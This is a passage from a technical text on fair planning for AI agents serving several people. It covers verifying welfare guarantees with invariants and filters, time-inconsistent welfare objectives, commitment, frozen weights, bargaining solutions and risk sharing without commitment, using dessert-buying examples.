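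Rounding also reduces the number of states, but the agent has to use the same rounded record as the verifier. If the agent rounds as in the planner of Peng and colleagues, with a grid width of $\alpha$ and no discounting, the true totals after $T$ steps are at most $T\alpha$ above the recorded totals $\hat{\mathbf R}$. For any increasing welfare function,

$$\mathbb E\,[W(\hat{\mathbf R})]\;\le\;\mathbb E\,[W(\mathbf R)]\;\le\;\mathbb E\,[W(\hat{\mathbf R}+T\alpha\mathbf 1)],$$

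where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The verifier thus proves a range for expected welfare. If the agent acts on exact totals instead, one rounded entry can cover situations in which it would act differently. The verifier must then consider every action the agent might take there and report the worst result. The guarantee is still valid, but it may be too weak to be useful.

A designer can sometimes avoid calculating any distribution of totals by finding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose the assistant keeps a marker for whose turn it is, starting with Ana. In a stocked week, it buys that person's favourite and moves the marker to the other person. In a bare week, it buys biscuits and leaves the marker where it is. We want to prove that the totals never differ by more than 5.

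We can't prove this by assuming only that the gap is at most 5 before each purchase. If Ana were 5 units ahead and it was her turn, another cake would put her 10 ahead. The invariant has to rule out this situation by including the marker:

> If it is Ana's turn, the totals are equal. If it is Ben's turn, Ana is 5 units ahead.

The invariant is true at the start, when both totals are 0. Cake puts Ana 5 ahead and passes the turn to Ben. A tart makes the totals equal and passes the turn back. Biscuits add 1 to both totals and leave the turn unchanged. It therefore remains true in all three cases, and the gap never exceeds 5.

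The proof uses no probabilities, so the limit holds even if the shelf is stocked much less often than the world model predicts. An assistant that buys cake in odd weeks and tart in even weeks has no such guarantee. If the shelf were bare in every even week, Ana would be 130 units ahead after a year.

A similar proof works for any number of people if the agent always serves someone with the lowest total and every reward is between 0 and $b$. If the lowest total is $m$ and nobody is above $m+b$, the person served ends at or below $m+b$, and nobody falls below $m$. So no two totals ever differ by more than $b$.

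A small gap doesn't show that anyone is well off, since an agent that gives nobody anything keeps the gap at zero. But a limit on the gap and a lower limit on the sum together set a minimum for what the worse-off person receives. Under the turn-taking rule, the household receives 5 units in the first week, when the shelf is stocked, and at least 2 units in each of the next 51 weeks. The sum after a year is therefore at least 107 units. Since the gap is at most 5, the worse-off person has at least 51 units in every run.

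The gap limit also makes Nash welfare easy to estimate. The expected sum after a year is

$$5+51\,(0.9\cdot5+0.1\cdot2)=244.7 .$$

The geometric mean is never more than half the sum, and it is less than 0.06 below that when the sum is at least 107 and the gap is at most 5. Expected Nash welfare therefore lies between 122.29 and 122.35. The verifier doesn't have to calculate the probability of any final total, because the welfare function is almost linear when people's totals stay close together. A policy that provably keeps the totals close can thus be much easier to verify than one that lets them diverge.

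### When the policy is a neural network

A neural network adds no difficulty in principle if the number of distinct inputs it can receive is manageable. The verifier runs the network once for each reachable combination of state, totals and time, records the action and builds the same Markov chain as before.

If the totals can grow without limit, no such list is complete. A network that correctly buys a tart at (5,0) may do something else at (505,500), and tests on short runs don't rule this out. The risk is greater if the network's training runs ended long before anyone had 500 units.

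The designer can make the check much easier by giving the network only the shelf's state and the gap. Suppose the network buys tart or salad when Ana is 5 units ahead, and cake or salad when Ben is 5 ahead. The gap then never exceeds 5, whatever the network buys when they are level. The verifier can confirm this by running the network on two inputs, because the assistant can buy only biscuits when the shelf is bare. But as we saw, the gap alone isn't always enough to maximise Nash welfare.

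When there are too many inputs to check separately, the verifier can check ranges. For example, it can let Ana's total vary between 20 and 21 and Ben's between 15 and 16, then calculate the lowest and highest scores the network could give each dessert. If the tart's lowest possible score is above the highest for every other dessert, the network buys the tart throughout that range. Otherwise, the verifier has to divide the range further or account for more than one possible purchase. The number of ranges grows quickly with the number of people. Dividing each of five people's totals into 100 intervals gives ten billion combinations.

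The designer can also put a simple filter between the network and the shop. If a purchase would push the gap above 5, the filter buys fruit salad instead. The designer then has to verify only the filter, and the proof remains valid after engineers retrain the network. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise let developers produce the underlying AI system by any method, as long as the verifier can establish that its output meets the specification.

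The filter still relies on an accurate record, so it can't detect that Ben values tarts less than the record shows. It also doesn't ensure high welfare. A network that buys fruit salad in every stocked week always passes, but it gives the household 4 units in each of those weeks instead of the 5 that taking turns would provide.

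## Will the plan still look optimal halfway through?

A proof about a policy holds only while the agent follows that policy. Many agents recompute their plans during a run, and the new plan may differ from the old one even if nothing unexpected has happened. The economist Robert Strotz drew attention to this problem in 1955, in work on people who plan their future spending and later want to change the plan. A plan is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and stays optimal, by the same objective, at every later point it can reach.

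With a nonlinear welfare function, a designer has to decide what "the same objective" means halfway through a run. By then, people have received part of their returns, and random events have ruled out some outcomes that the original plan allowed for.

Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, prove a general test for time consistency. The test compares two plans that are identical before some time $t$. If the first scores at least as high as the second at time $t$, whatever has happened by then, it must also score at least as high at every earlier time. When an objective always meets this condition, every optimal plan is time-consistent, whatever plans are available. Otherwise, some set of available plans leads to an inconsistent choice.

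### Restarting the count

Expected welfare passes this test if the agent keeps counting past rewards. Let $h$ be a history that the agent may have seen by time $t$, and $\mathbf R_h$ the totals at that point. The expected welfare of a plan is

$$\sum_h \Pr(h)\;\mathbb E\bigl[W(\mathbf R_h+\text{future})\mid h\bigr].$$

Changing the plan after one history affects only one term of this sum. If the change raised that term, it would also raise the sum, so the original plan could not have been optimal. An agent that recomputes its plan from the augmented state therefore never finds one better than the original.

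Maximising expected welfare leads to inconsistent plans when the agent resets its totals partway through. Suppose a household assistant stocks a shelf for two weeks, choosing one dessert each week to maximise Nash welfare. It plans to buy a cake and then a tart, for totals of (5,5). After buying the cake, it replans for the remaining week with the totals reset to zero. Cake and tart now each score 0 and fruit salad scores 2, so the assistant buys the salad. The final totals are (7,2), with a welfare of 3.74 instead of 5.

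The damage can continue indefinitely if the horizon also moves. Suppose the shelf is always stocked, and every week the assistant plans two weeks ahead with an empty record. Buying cake then tart scores the same as buying tart then cake. If the software breaks the tie in favour of cake, the assistant buys cake every week and plans a tart for the next, so Ben never gets a tart. With the same two-week horizon but a full record, the assistant could postpone the tart once. But once the totals reach (10,0), the best plan is two tarts, so Ben gets his first tart by the third week.

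Cohen and Elliott show that decisions with a moving horizon are not time-consistent in general, even when the underlying measure passes their test. Their examples come from finance, where the Basel II rules require banks to calculate market risk over the next ten days and credit risk over the next year, and both periods move forward as time passes.

### Tossing the coin again

Maximising the welfare of expected returns can lead to inconsistent plans even if the agent remembers everything. Suppose an agent that maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns must give one indivisible cake, worth 1 to either person, to Ana or Ben. Before a fair coin toss to decide who gets it, the expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), with a welfare of 0.5. Giving the cake to either person without a toss scores 0, so the toss is best.

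Suppose Ana wins the toss. If the agent now applies the same objective to what can still happen, giving her the cake yields (1,0), which scores 0, while another toss yields (0.5,0.5) again, which scores 0.5. The agent therefore tosses again, and the comparison is the same after every result. It always plans to hand over the cake after one more toss, so it keeps tossing and nobody ever gets the cake.

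The record of accumulated rewards doesn't help, because it is (0,0) both before and after the toss. Other welfare functions have a milder form of the same difficulty. With Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, handing over the cake scores 0.3, so another toss looks better if it spoils less than 40% of the cake.

Cohen and Elliott's test shows where this objective goes wrong. One plan gives the whole cake to the winner of the toss, and another gives each person a sure 0.4 (from some other dessert, say). Whoever wins, the sure plan scores 0.4 after the toss and the cake plan scores 0. Before the toss, the sure plan still scores 0.4, but the cake plan scores 0.5. So a plan can score higher than another after every possible result, yet lower beforehand.

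An agent can also make both people worse off by revising its plan. Suppose a bakery makes one cake that can be divided between Ana and Ben. The cake is equally likely to be chocolate, worth 10 to Ana and 1 to Ben, or lemon, worth 1 to Ana and 10 to Ben. Before the flavor is known, the best plan is to give the whole cake to whoever likes it more, which gives each person an expected return of 5.

On Saturday the cake turns out to be chocolate. Giving all of it to Ana now yields a Nash welfare of 0, while splitting it equally gives returns of (5, 0.5) and a Nash welfare of 1.58. If the agent splits whichever cake arrives, the expected returns fall to (2.75, 2.75). Each person's expected return is then 45% lower than it could have been, even though the agent maximises welfare each time it decides.

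### Do past chances still count?

Machina (1989) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that the mistake is to ignore risks people have already borne. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell his example in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. A mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that, by her own preferences, she should toss again, and she replies that he has had his chance.

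Her reply has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the agent reached the present point with probability $p$. Let $\mathbf b$ be what the other possible histories contribute to expected returns, and $\mathbf v$ the expected returns of a plan from here on, including what people have already received. The agent then maximises

$$W(\mathbf b+p\,\mathbf v)$$

instead of $W(\mathbf v)$. After Ana wins the cake, $p$ is one half and $\mathbf b$ is (0,0.5), because Ben would have had the cake if the coin had landed the other way. Handing the cake to Ana gives (0.5,0.5), which scores 0.5. Another toss gives (0.25,0.75), which scores 0.43. The agent therefore keeps to the plan.

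The rule allows some second draws. Suppose the first coin favoured Ana with probability 0.9, and she wins. Handing her the cake would give overall chances of 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. If the agent instead holds a second draw that gives Ben a 4/9 chance, each person's overall chance becomes one half, and the agent has no reason to hold a third.

To apply this rule to $n$ people, an agent has to store $n+1$ numbers, $p$ and $\mathbf b$, in addition to the accumulated rewards. These numbers describe things that never happened, so nobody can check them from what people received. If the agent loses the record of a toss, or is installed just after someone else has tossed, it will toss again. Two agents can therefore apply the rule correctly to the same people and the same cake but make different choices because their records differ.

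The designer also has to decide how far back the record should go. Ben could argue that the toss was only the latest of many draws and that he had worse luck in the earlier ones, and Ana could say the same. Machina's argument explains why past chances may matter, but not which ones the designer should count.

A deeper objection is that a lost chance is worth nothing to the person who lost it. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) quotes the mathematician Alexander Shapiro's requirement that optimal decisions not depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. On this view, once the coin has landed, the cake Ben would have had with a different result is irrelevant.

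For the single cake, Machina's position is more convincing. The only reason to toss was to give each person a fair chance. Ben has had his chance, and an agent that tosses forever never gives either of them the cake. Someone who thinks, after the toss, that Ben's getting no cake should decide the matter has a good reason to use expected welfare from the start.

The case for counting other histories is even stronger when the same plan runs many times for the same people. If the bakery makes a cake every Saturday, the lemon cakes arrive on other Saturdays, so the vector $\mathbf b$ represents desserts that Ben will actually eat.

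### Deciding before or after the news

If a welfare rule can give different answers before and after a draw, people may care about when the agent decides. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studies which rules avoid this. A rule picks one allocation from the set of possible utility allocations. These sets are convex, so mixtures of allocations are possible, and comprehensive, so people can always throw some utility away.

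Suppose chance selects one of two such sets. An agent that decides early chooses an allocation for each set and applies the rule to the averages across both sets. An agent that decides late waits to see which set was selected and applies the rule to that set alone. The table compares the expected returns for the Saturday cake.

| Rule | Decide before the cake is known | Decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|
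| Utilitarian | (5,5) | (5,5) |
| Nash | (5,5) | (2.75,2.75) |
| Egalitarian | (5,5) | (0.91,0.91) |

The late egalitarian agent does worst because it gives 10/11 of each cake to the person who hardly likes it.

Myerson's first theorem is that a rule must be utilitarian if it is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition, which requires early and late decisions to have the same expected result. So the only efficient rules for which timing never matters are those that maximize the sum of people's utilities, or a sum with fixed weights.

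His second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity, under which nobody loses on average if the agent decides early. It also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that removing an option the rule didn't pick doesn't change the choice. Only utilitarian or egalitarian rules satisfy all three conditions.

An egalitarian rule qualifies if it always gives people equal amounts. If everyone can have $e$ in one case and $e'$ in the other, an agent that decides early can give everyone at least the average of the two.

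Under Nash welfare, a person can have a reason to ask the agent to delay its decision. Suppose a present worth 1 arrives, and it is equally likely to be one that only Ana can use or one that she and Ben can share. If the agent decides after seeing which present arrives, it divides a shared present equally, so the expected returns are 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. If it decides beforehand, it plans to give Ben the whole of a shared present, and each expects 0.5. Ana therefore gains 0.25 from a delay. Egalitarian welfare with ties broken in favour of the better-off has the same problem. A strictly equal rule avoids it only by throwing away Ana's own present when it arrives.

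### What people do with lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people change their minds about fairness as a draw proceeds. Their 702 subjects, at the University of California, San Diego, divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families who appeared equally deserving. A computer had already allocated ten of the 20 tickets, often unequally, and the subject allocated the other ten. One ticket then won a real $10 donation for the family that held it.

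Suppose the computer gives all its tickets to family A. A subject who wants equal overall chances gives all ten of theirs to family B. If the subject then learns that one of their own tickets won, and may reallocate those ten, they can leave family B with the prize or divide the tickets equally. Dividing them equally gives family A an overall chance of 75%, which is the 50% chance that a computer ticket wins plus half of the remaining 50%.

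In one group, 71 subjects first made four ordinary allocations. They then made four more, which the researchers unexpectedly let them revise if one of their own tickets had won. About two thirds of these initial allocations made the overall chances equal. Subjects revised 68% of the allocations they could, and 71% of the revisions split their own tickets equally.

Across this group and three similar ones, subjects chose equal overall chances and then switched to an equal split after the news in 44% of the pairs of choices. In only 17%, they chose equal overall chances and kept to them, like the mother in Machina's example. Experience with both kinds of choice made little difference.

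These preferences were fairly strong. In another group, the researchers offered to increase the prize if the subject moved all ten of their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Subjects refused 75% of the time when the increase was 10 cents, and still refused 47% of the time when it was 5 dollars.

Such a reversal looks like a change of mind, and people who expect to change their minds may want to prevent it. The researchers therefore let 72 subjects, who had all had chances to revise in earlier rounds, decide whether to keep the option to revise.

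| Subjects | Chose to give up revision | Chose to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 30% |
| Those who had twice moved from equal overall chances to an equal split | 17% | over 50% |
| Those who had never revised | over 65% | 12% |

The rest were indifferent. Commitment was most popular among the subjects least likely to revise, who may simply have wanted to avoid entering their choice again. Another 46 subjects wrote instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. Of these instructions, 57% split the tickets equally and 16% kept the overall chances equal, almost the same as when other subjects decided after hearing the news.

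Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most subjects follow a simple rule of dividing equally whatever is at stake in the question before them. The subjects are consistent by that rule, even though it produces unequal overall chances. The researchers leave open whether subjects accept that a revision gives one family a 75% chance or fail to notice it. The subjects were also students with no stake in the result, and few were strongly conservative.

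The experiments suggest a problem for anyone designing a fair agent that asks people for their views. If the agent asks Ana and Ben after every draw what is fair, their answers may add up to a plan that neither would choose if they saw the overall chances. Asking them in advance about each contingency may not help, since the written instructions had the same result.

### Ways to keep the plan

The most direct remedy is to calculate the plan once and stick to it. This is easier for software than for people, because engineers can store the policy and leave out the code that makes new plans. The plan for the single cake then becomes "toss once and give the cake to the winner", and the plan for Saturday keeps its expected returns of (5,5).

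Commitment is a disadvantage if the model is wrong. If Ben develops an allergy or the bakery changes its recipes, the agent should revise its plan. Its engineers have to distinguish this kind of revision from a second toss. One way to do this is to let the agent correct the model and then recompute the whole plan from the original starting point, still counting past draws.

Commitment also makes consistency almost trivial. Cohen and Elliott point out that if an investor may only buy assets and hold them, every choice is time-consistent, because the investor has no later decision to make. The investor may still become dissatisfied with the plan. Ben may also be dissatisfied when the agent refuses another toss, and if he can leave the arrangement, the agent's commitment alone won't keep him in it.

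### Freezing the weights

A designer can also turn the welfare function into fixed weights at the best plan. Suppose $\mathbf v^*$ is the best vector of expected returns, and $W$ is concave and differentiable there. Set each person's weight to the rate at which welfare rises with their return:

$$w_i=\frac{\partial W}{\partial v_i}(\mathbf v^*).$$

If the agent can randomise, the achievable expected returns form a convex set. Moving a little way from $\mathbf v^*$ towards any other achievable vector $\mathbf v$ can't raise welfare, so

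$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v\le\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v^* .$$

The plan that maximises $W$ therefore also maximises a weighted sum. A weighted sum is additive, so the plan remains optimal under those weights at every later point it can reach.

For the Saturday cake, $\mathbf v^*$ is (5,5) and both Nash weights are one half. When a chocolate cake arrives, giving it to Ana adds 5 to the weighted sum and giving it to Ben adds 0.5. The agent therefore gives it to Ana, as originally planned, and doesn't need to remember that the cake could have been lemon.

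The weights are less useful for the indivisible cake. They are again one half each, so handing the cake to Ana after she wins scores as high as another toss, and the agent no longer has a reason to toss forever. But giving Ana the cake without any toss scores equally high, so with these weights the agent has no reason to hold the toss at all.

Such ties are unavoidable whenever the best plan mixes options with different returns. The weighted score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts, so if one part scored below the maximum, another would have to score above it, which is impossible. Because every part ties, the agent needs the original probabilities as well as the weights to follow the plan.

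Small errors in the weights matter in such cases. On the shelf that is always stocked, with $\gamma=0.9$, a weekly coin toss between cake and tart has expected returns of (25,25). If an engineer rounds the weights to 0.51 for Ana and 0.49 for Ben, the agent buys cake every week, and the returns are (50,0). Updating the weights from people's running totals, as the mobile-phone scheduler does, would correct this, but the weights would then no longer be frozen.

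Egalitarian welfare needs more care because it has no gradient where two people's returns are equal. The designer has to find weights under which no achievable plan scores higher than the welfare-optimal one. Those weights depend on the available options as well as the welfare function.

### Carrying over what is spent

Some fair objectives take the form of a limit, such as "Ben's expected return must be at least 40". Limits on averages can also make a plan look wrong halfway through. Chong and colleagues analyse an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996:

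1. With probability one half, chance sends the agent to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states.
2. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a region that pays 10 dollars a step and one that pays 20 dollars a step but has it in bad states 10% of the time.
3. On average, the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states.

The 20-dollar region breaks the limit when judged from the start, because 20% and 10% average to 15%. But if the agent began at the point of choice, it would take the 20 dollars, because 10% is within the limit.

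Chong and colleagues resolve this by carrying over the part of the limit that the other branch uses up. At the point of choice, the remaining limit is 5%, since the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. The original plan is optimal for this stricter problem. They also prove that if the limit has a fixed penalty weight, the same Bellman equation holds at every point the plan can reach. This doesn't make the plan optimal there under the original limit, because the plan may break that limit if the agent treats the point as a new start.

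The remaining limit can be too loose as well as too strict. Suppose Ben must receive at least 40 units on average, and he receives 41 in 99% of runs. The agent could give him nothing in the other 1%, and his average would still be 40.59. The plan is consistent, but it doesn't protect Ben in the unusual runs where he may need it most. This is a practical example of Shapiro's objection, since what the agent owes Ben in one run depends on what he would have received in others.

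### Planning for all outcomes at once

In *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) study an investor who wants a high average return and a low variance. Variance depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the plan that is best at the start is generally not the best later, even under the same objective. They restore the Bellman equation by using the probability distribution of the investor's wealth as the state. An action is then a rule that assigns an investment to every possible level of wealth. For a known starting wealth, the resulting plan is the one the investor would have committed to at the start.

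The method can be adapted to the welfare of expected returns. Let $\mu_t(s)$ be the probability that the environment is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $\mathbf m_t$ the expected rewards so far. Without discounting, if the agent uses a rule $\delta_t$, both follow without any randomness:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu_{t+1}(s')&=\sum_{s,a}\mu_t(s)\,\delta_t(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s'),\\
\mathbf m_{t+1}&=\mathbf m_t+\sum_{s,a}\mu_t(s)\,\delta_t(a\mid s)\,\mathbf r(s,a).
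\end{aligned}
$$

Final welfare is $W(\mathbf m_T)$, and the planner can work backwards from there. In the coin problem, the state after the toss is "Ana won with probability one half and Ben won with probability one half". The planner chooses a rule for both cases, such as giving the cake to the winner, and never recalculates after seeing who won.

This takes more computation, because probabilities and averages vary continuously. Even without randomisation, an environment with ten states and four actions has about a million possible rules at each step. The method also builds Machina's answer into the state. The planner chooses what is best for all possible outcomes together, so Ben's question about the outcome that occurred never arises.

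### Bargaining with one's later selves

The last remedy is to plan on the assumption that the agent will reconsider. Strotz proposed that a planner who can't commit should choose the best plan they will actually follow. Later work treats the decision at each step as the move of a separate player, who expects the later players to act in their own interest. The result is an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own decision.

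An equilibrium can be consistent but wasteful. Suppose the agent may toss a coin for the indivisible cake at most ten times, and every toss after the first spoils 10% of what is left. After the tenth toss, the agent has to hand over the cake. After any earlier toss, handing it over scores 0 and tossing again scores more, so the agent uses all ten tosses. Each person can then expect only 0.19 of a cake, compared with 0.5 if the agent had committed to the result of the first toss.

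Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare an equilibrium plan with the committed plan for an investor, using an example with one risky asset. The two plans are identical over a single period. Compared with holding only the safe asset, by their formulas, the committed plan raises the investor's score by 0.48 over ten periods and the equilibrium plan raises it by 0.40. Over 50 periods, the gains are 6.1 and 2.0. These figures concern financial risk and don't carry over to welfare, but they show that the loss from being unable to commit can grow quickly with the horizon.

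### When people discount differently

Even a weighted sum can lead to inconsistent plans if people discount the future differently. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 a week, Ben's is 0.5, and the agent gives them equal weights. In three weeks it can buy either a cake worth 5 to Ana or a tart worth 8 to Ben. Today, the cake is worth $5\times0.9^3\approx3.65$ and the tart $8\times0.5^3=1$, so the agent plans to buy the cake. If it restarts the discounting when the day comes, it compares 5 with 8 and buys the tart.

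Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that when people with different discount rates share one stream of consumption, every Pareto-efficient method of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless it follows only one person's preferences. In 2023 Silviu Pitis proved a related result for artificial agents. When objectives have different discount factors, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine them and satisfy a set of plausible axioms. Pitis proposes a reward that depends on the past, with one extra parameter for each objective.

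In the example, the agent can stay consistent by remembering how far each person's weight has fallen since the start. After three weeks, Ben's weight is 17% of Ana's, so the tart counts as 1.4 against the cake's 5 and the agent keeps to its plan. But after ten weeks, Ben's weight is only 0.3% of Ana's, so the agent hardly considers him, although he still enjoys a tart as much as he did at the start.

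## Can the parties be expected to keep the agreement?

Engineers can build an agent that always follows its original plan, but the people it serves may change their minds. If they can leave or insist on renegotiating, the plan works only if each of them still wants to keep it later.

Suppose Ana and Ben bargain over two rounds, and neither gets anything in a round unless both agree. In round one they can take (4,0) or (1,1), with Ana's units listed first. In round two they divide 4 units. In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, where a gain is what someone gets beyond what they would have without an agreement. At the start neither has anything to fall back on, so they maximise the product of their totals. The best plan takes (4,0) first and then gives Ben all 4 units, for totals of (4,4).

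In round two, Ana may want to bargain from scratch. If they do, they split the 4 units equally, and the totals are (6,2). If Ben foresees this, he has no reason to accept (4,0) in round one, because he gets 2 units in round two whether or not he accepts. He insists on (1,1), and both end with 3 units.

| Round two | Round one | Totals | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep the plan | (4,0) | (4,4) | 4 |
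| They bargain afresh, which Ben didn't expect | (4,0) | (6,2) | 3.46 |
| They bargain afresh, as Ben expected | (1,1) | (3,3) | 3 |

The last row depends on Ben's power to refuse. An agent that chose alone and expected an equal split in round two would still take (4,0), since 3.46 is more than 3.

A record of past rewards makes the original plan optimal again in round two. If Ana has 4 units and gets $x$ more, the product of the totals is

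$$(4+x)(4-x)=16-x^2 ,$$

which is largest at $x=0$, so the agent gives Ben everything. But Ana gains nothing by staying for this, since she already has her 4 units and keeps them if she leaves. For a bargainer, those units are part of what she falls back on, so they drop out of her gain. The product of gains is $x(4-x)$, which is largest at $x=2$, the same as if the first round had never happened.

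The agent could offer Ana a share of round two to keep her in the agreement. If she gets $x$, Ben ends with $4-x$. He accepts (4,0) in round one only if $4-x$ is at least the 3 units he can secure by insisting on (1,1). The agent can therefore offer Ana at most 1 unit, but she expects 2 from new talks.

### Paying people along the way

In a differential game, people act continuously over time. They may agree on a solution at the start and find, partway through, that the same bargaining rule recommends a different one. Alain Haurie raised this weakness of bargaining solutions in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976).

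Leon Petrosyan introduced the idea of a time-consistent cooperative solution in 1977 and, with Danilov, proposed a payment schedule to achieve it. *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (2025) applies the schedule to players who pollute a shared environment. At every moment, each player's payments so far, plus what the solution would give them if the game started at that point, must equal what they were promised at the beginning.

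In a game with separate rounds, let $\boldsymbol\xi(t)$ be what the bargaining solution gives people for the rest of the game if they bargain at the start of round $t$. The schedule pays

$$\mathbf w(t)=\boldsymbol\xi(t)-\boldsymbol\xi(t+1).$$

In the example, $\boldsymbol\xi(1)$ is (4,4) and $\boldsymbol\xi(2)$ is (2,2), so each person should receive 2 units in round one. They choose (4,0), and Ana gives Ben 2 of her 4 units. In round two, new talks split the 4 units equally, giving each person the 2 units still due under the agreement. Each person receives 4 units in total, and neither can gain by reopening the talks.

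The schedule changes when people are paid but not their totals. It requires something that Ana can hand over. If her 4 units are the pleasure of eating cake, she can't pass half of it to Ben, so they would need money or another good that both value. The formula can also give a negative payment. If fresh talks in round two would give Ana 5 units but the agreement promises her only 4 in total, she has to pay 1 unit at the start.

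Chistyakov (2021) disproves, with a counterexample, a known claim that Pareto optimality is always dynamically stable in differential games. The claim might seem plausible because, when payoffs add up, any improvement to the rest of a plan also improves the whole. This would make efficiency easier to preserve than a fair division.

A payment schedule that works while everyone follows it can still fail once someone breaks it. If Ana takes the (4,0) and keeps all of it, new talks in round two still give her 2 more units, and she ends with 6. Ben could threaten to refuse any deal in round two, but he would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat, so Ana has little reason to believe it. A stronger requirement is that the plans form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each person's plan remains in their interest at every point, including points reached only after a broken promise. The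 agent can avoid the problem here by holding the units and distributing them itself, so that Ana never has the chance to keep Ben's share.

### Bargaining in stages

Some bargaining rules are less sensitive than others to the order of the talks. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, characterised one family of such rules with an axiom about step-by-step negotiation. Suppose people first bargain over a small set of options, then over a larger set that contains the small one, with the first result as their fallback. The axiom requires the final result to be the same as if they had bargained over the larger set from the start.

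Proportional solutions satisfy this condition. They make people's gains as large as possible while keeping them in a fixed ratio, and in the egalitarian solution the gains are equal. If people who have gained equally then gain equally again, their total gains are still equal, so the order doesn't matter.

The Nash solution doesn't satisfy the axiom in general. Suppose Ana and Ben first make a provisional deal over round one alone, and can randomise. The Nash solution is then (4,0) with probability one third and (1,1) otherwise, which gives expected gains of (2,0.67). They then bargain over both rounds together, with this deal as the fallback.

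| Rule | Both rounds at once | Provisional deal | Final result after the provisional deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4,4) | (1,1) | (4,4) |
| Nash | (4,4) | (2,0.67) | (4.67,3.33) |

Round one favours Ana, so the Nash deal over that round alone puts her ahead. She carries this lead into the later talks, where each gains another 2.67.

The axiom covers provisional deals, which people can still replace. In the second stage, the egalitarian bargainers give up (1,1) for (4,0). If they settled each round for good before looking at the next, they would take (1,1) and then (2,2), and end with 3 each. Under the egalitarian rule, the order in which they negotiate therefore doesn't affect the outcome, but irreversible choices that ignore what comes later can still hurt them.

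The egalitarian rule depends on the scale of people's rewards. If Ben's rewards were recorded as numbers twice as large, equal recorded gains in round two would leave him with only 1.33 of the 4 units. Strict equality can also mean giving up gains that would leave nobody worse off. The Nash solution avoids both problems, but it lets a bargainer gain by choosing what to discuss first, which the egalitarian rule prevents.

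### When the future is the only enforcement

If Ana and Ben expect to face the same two rounds every month, Ana has more to lose by reopening the talks. Suppose they return to (3,3) a month if she ever does so, and next month counts $\beta$ times as much as this one. In round two she can gain 2 units at once, but then she loses 1 unit in every later month. She keeps the agreement if

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\ge 2 ,$$

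which holds when $\beta$ is at least two thirds. The threat is credible because (3,3) is what they would each choose if they didn't trust one another.

For a smaller $\beta$, the agreement may hold if Ana gets a share of round two. At $\beta=0.5$, she must receive half a unit, which makes the monthly totals (4.5,3.5). If $\beta$ is below one third, she would need more than 1 unit, and Ben would do better to insist on (1,1).

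Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studies this kind of agreement between two people whose incomes vary. In each period, chance divides a fixed amount of a good between them, and then each can give some of theirs to the other, but nobody can force them to. His examples are gifts within a village or a family, where people can see each other's luck but have no contract.

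The worst credible punishment is to stop sharing forever. It is credible because if neither expects a gift from the other, neither has a reason to give one. An arrangement can therefore last if, in every situation, each person finds it at least as good as keeping their current income and living alone afterwards. For Ana, who has income $y_s$ in situation $s$, this means

$$u(c_s)+\beta U_s\;\ge\;u(y_s)+\beta V_{\text{alone}} ,$$

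where $c_s$ is what she consumes, $U_s$ is the utility she can expect from the next period onwards, and $V_{\text{alone}}$ is what she could expect without sharing.

$U_s$ is a promise, and Kocherlakota uses it as the planner's state variable. A planner enters each period having promised Ana an expected utility of $U$. For every possible situation, it chooses what she consumes now and what to promise her for later, so that the average equals $U$. Subject to this and to both people's willingness to stay, it makes Ben as well off as possible:

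$$V(U)=\max\sum_s\pi_s\bigl[u(Y-c_s)+\beta V(U_s)\bigr],\qquad \sum_s\pi_s\bigl[u(c_s)+\beta U_s\bigr]=U ,$$

where $\pi_s$ is the probability of situation $s$ and $Y$ is the total income. The planner doesn't need to know anything about the past except the promise.

There are three cases:

1. If neither person would rather leave, the promise stays the same.
2. If Ana would otherwise leave, the planner raises her promise enough to keep her.
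3. If Ben would otherwise leave, the planner lowers her promise, which leaves more for him.

In the last two cases, the old promise stops mattering, because the new one depends only on what the tempted person could get by leaving.

Suppose two people receive 4 units between them each week, and the split is equally likely to be (4,0), (2,2) or (0,4). Each person's utility is the square root of what they consume, and they would like to have 2 units every week. This is possible only if next week counts for at least 68% as much as this one. At 60%, whoever receives all 4 units would leave the agreement unless they kept about 2.43, which leaves 1.57 for the other person.

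This division persists until the other person has a week with all 4 units. If several weeks of (2,2) follow Ana's lucky week, Ben gives her 0.43 units in each of them, although their incomes are equal. When Ben then has a lucky week, the division reverses in the same way whether Ana had been lucky once or five times before.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment*, also shows that if people are patient enough for some completely stable division to last, every efficient arrangement eventually settles into one. Otherwise, their shares keep changing. Kocherlakota adds that economists can use the way history matters to distinguish a lack of commitment from other causes of incomplete sharing, such as private information.

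### Weights that remember who wanted to leave

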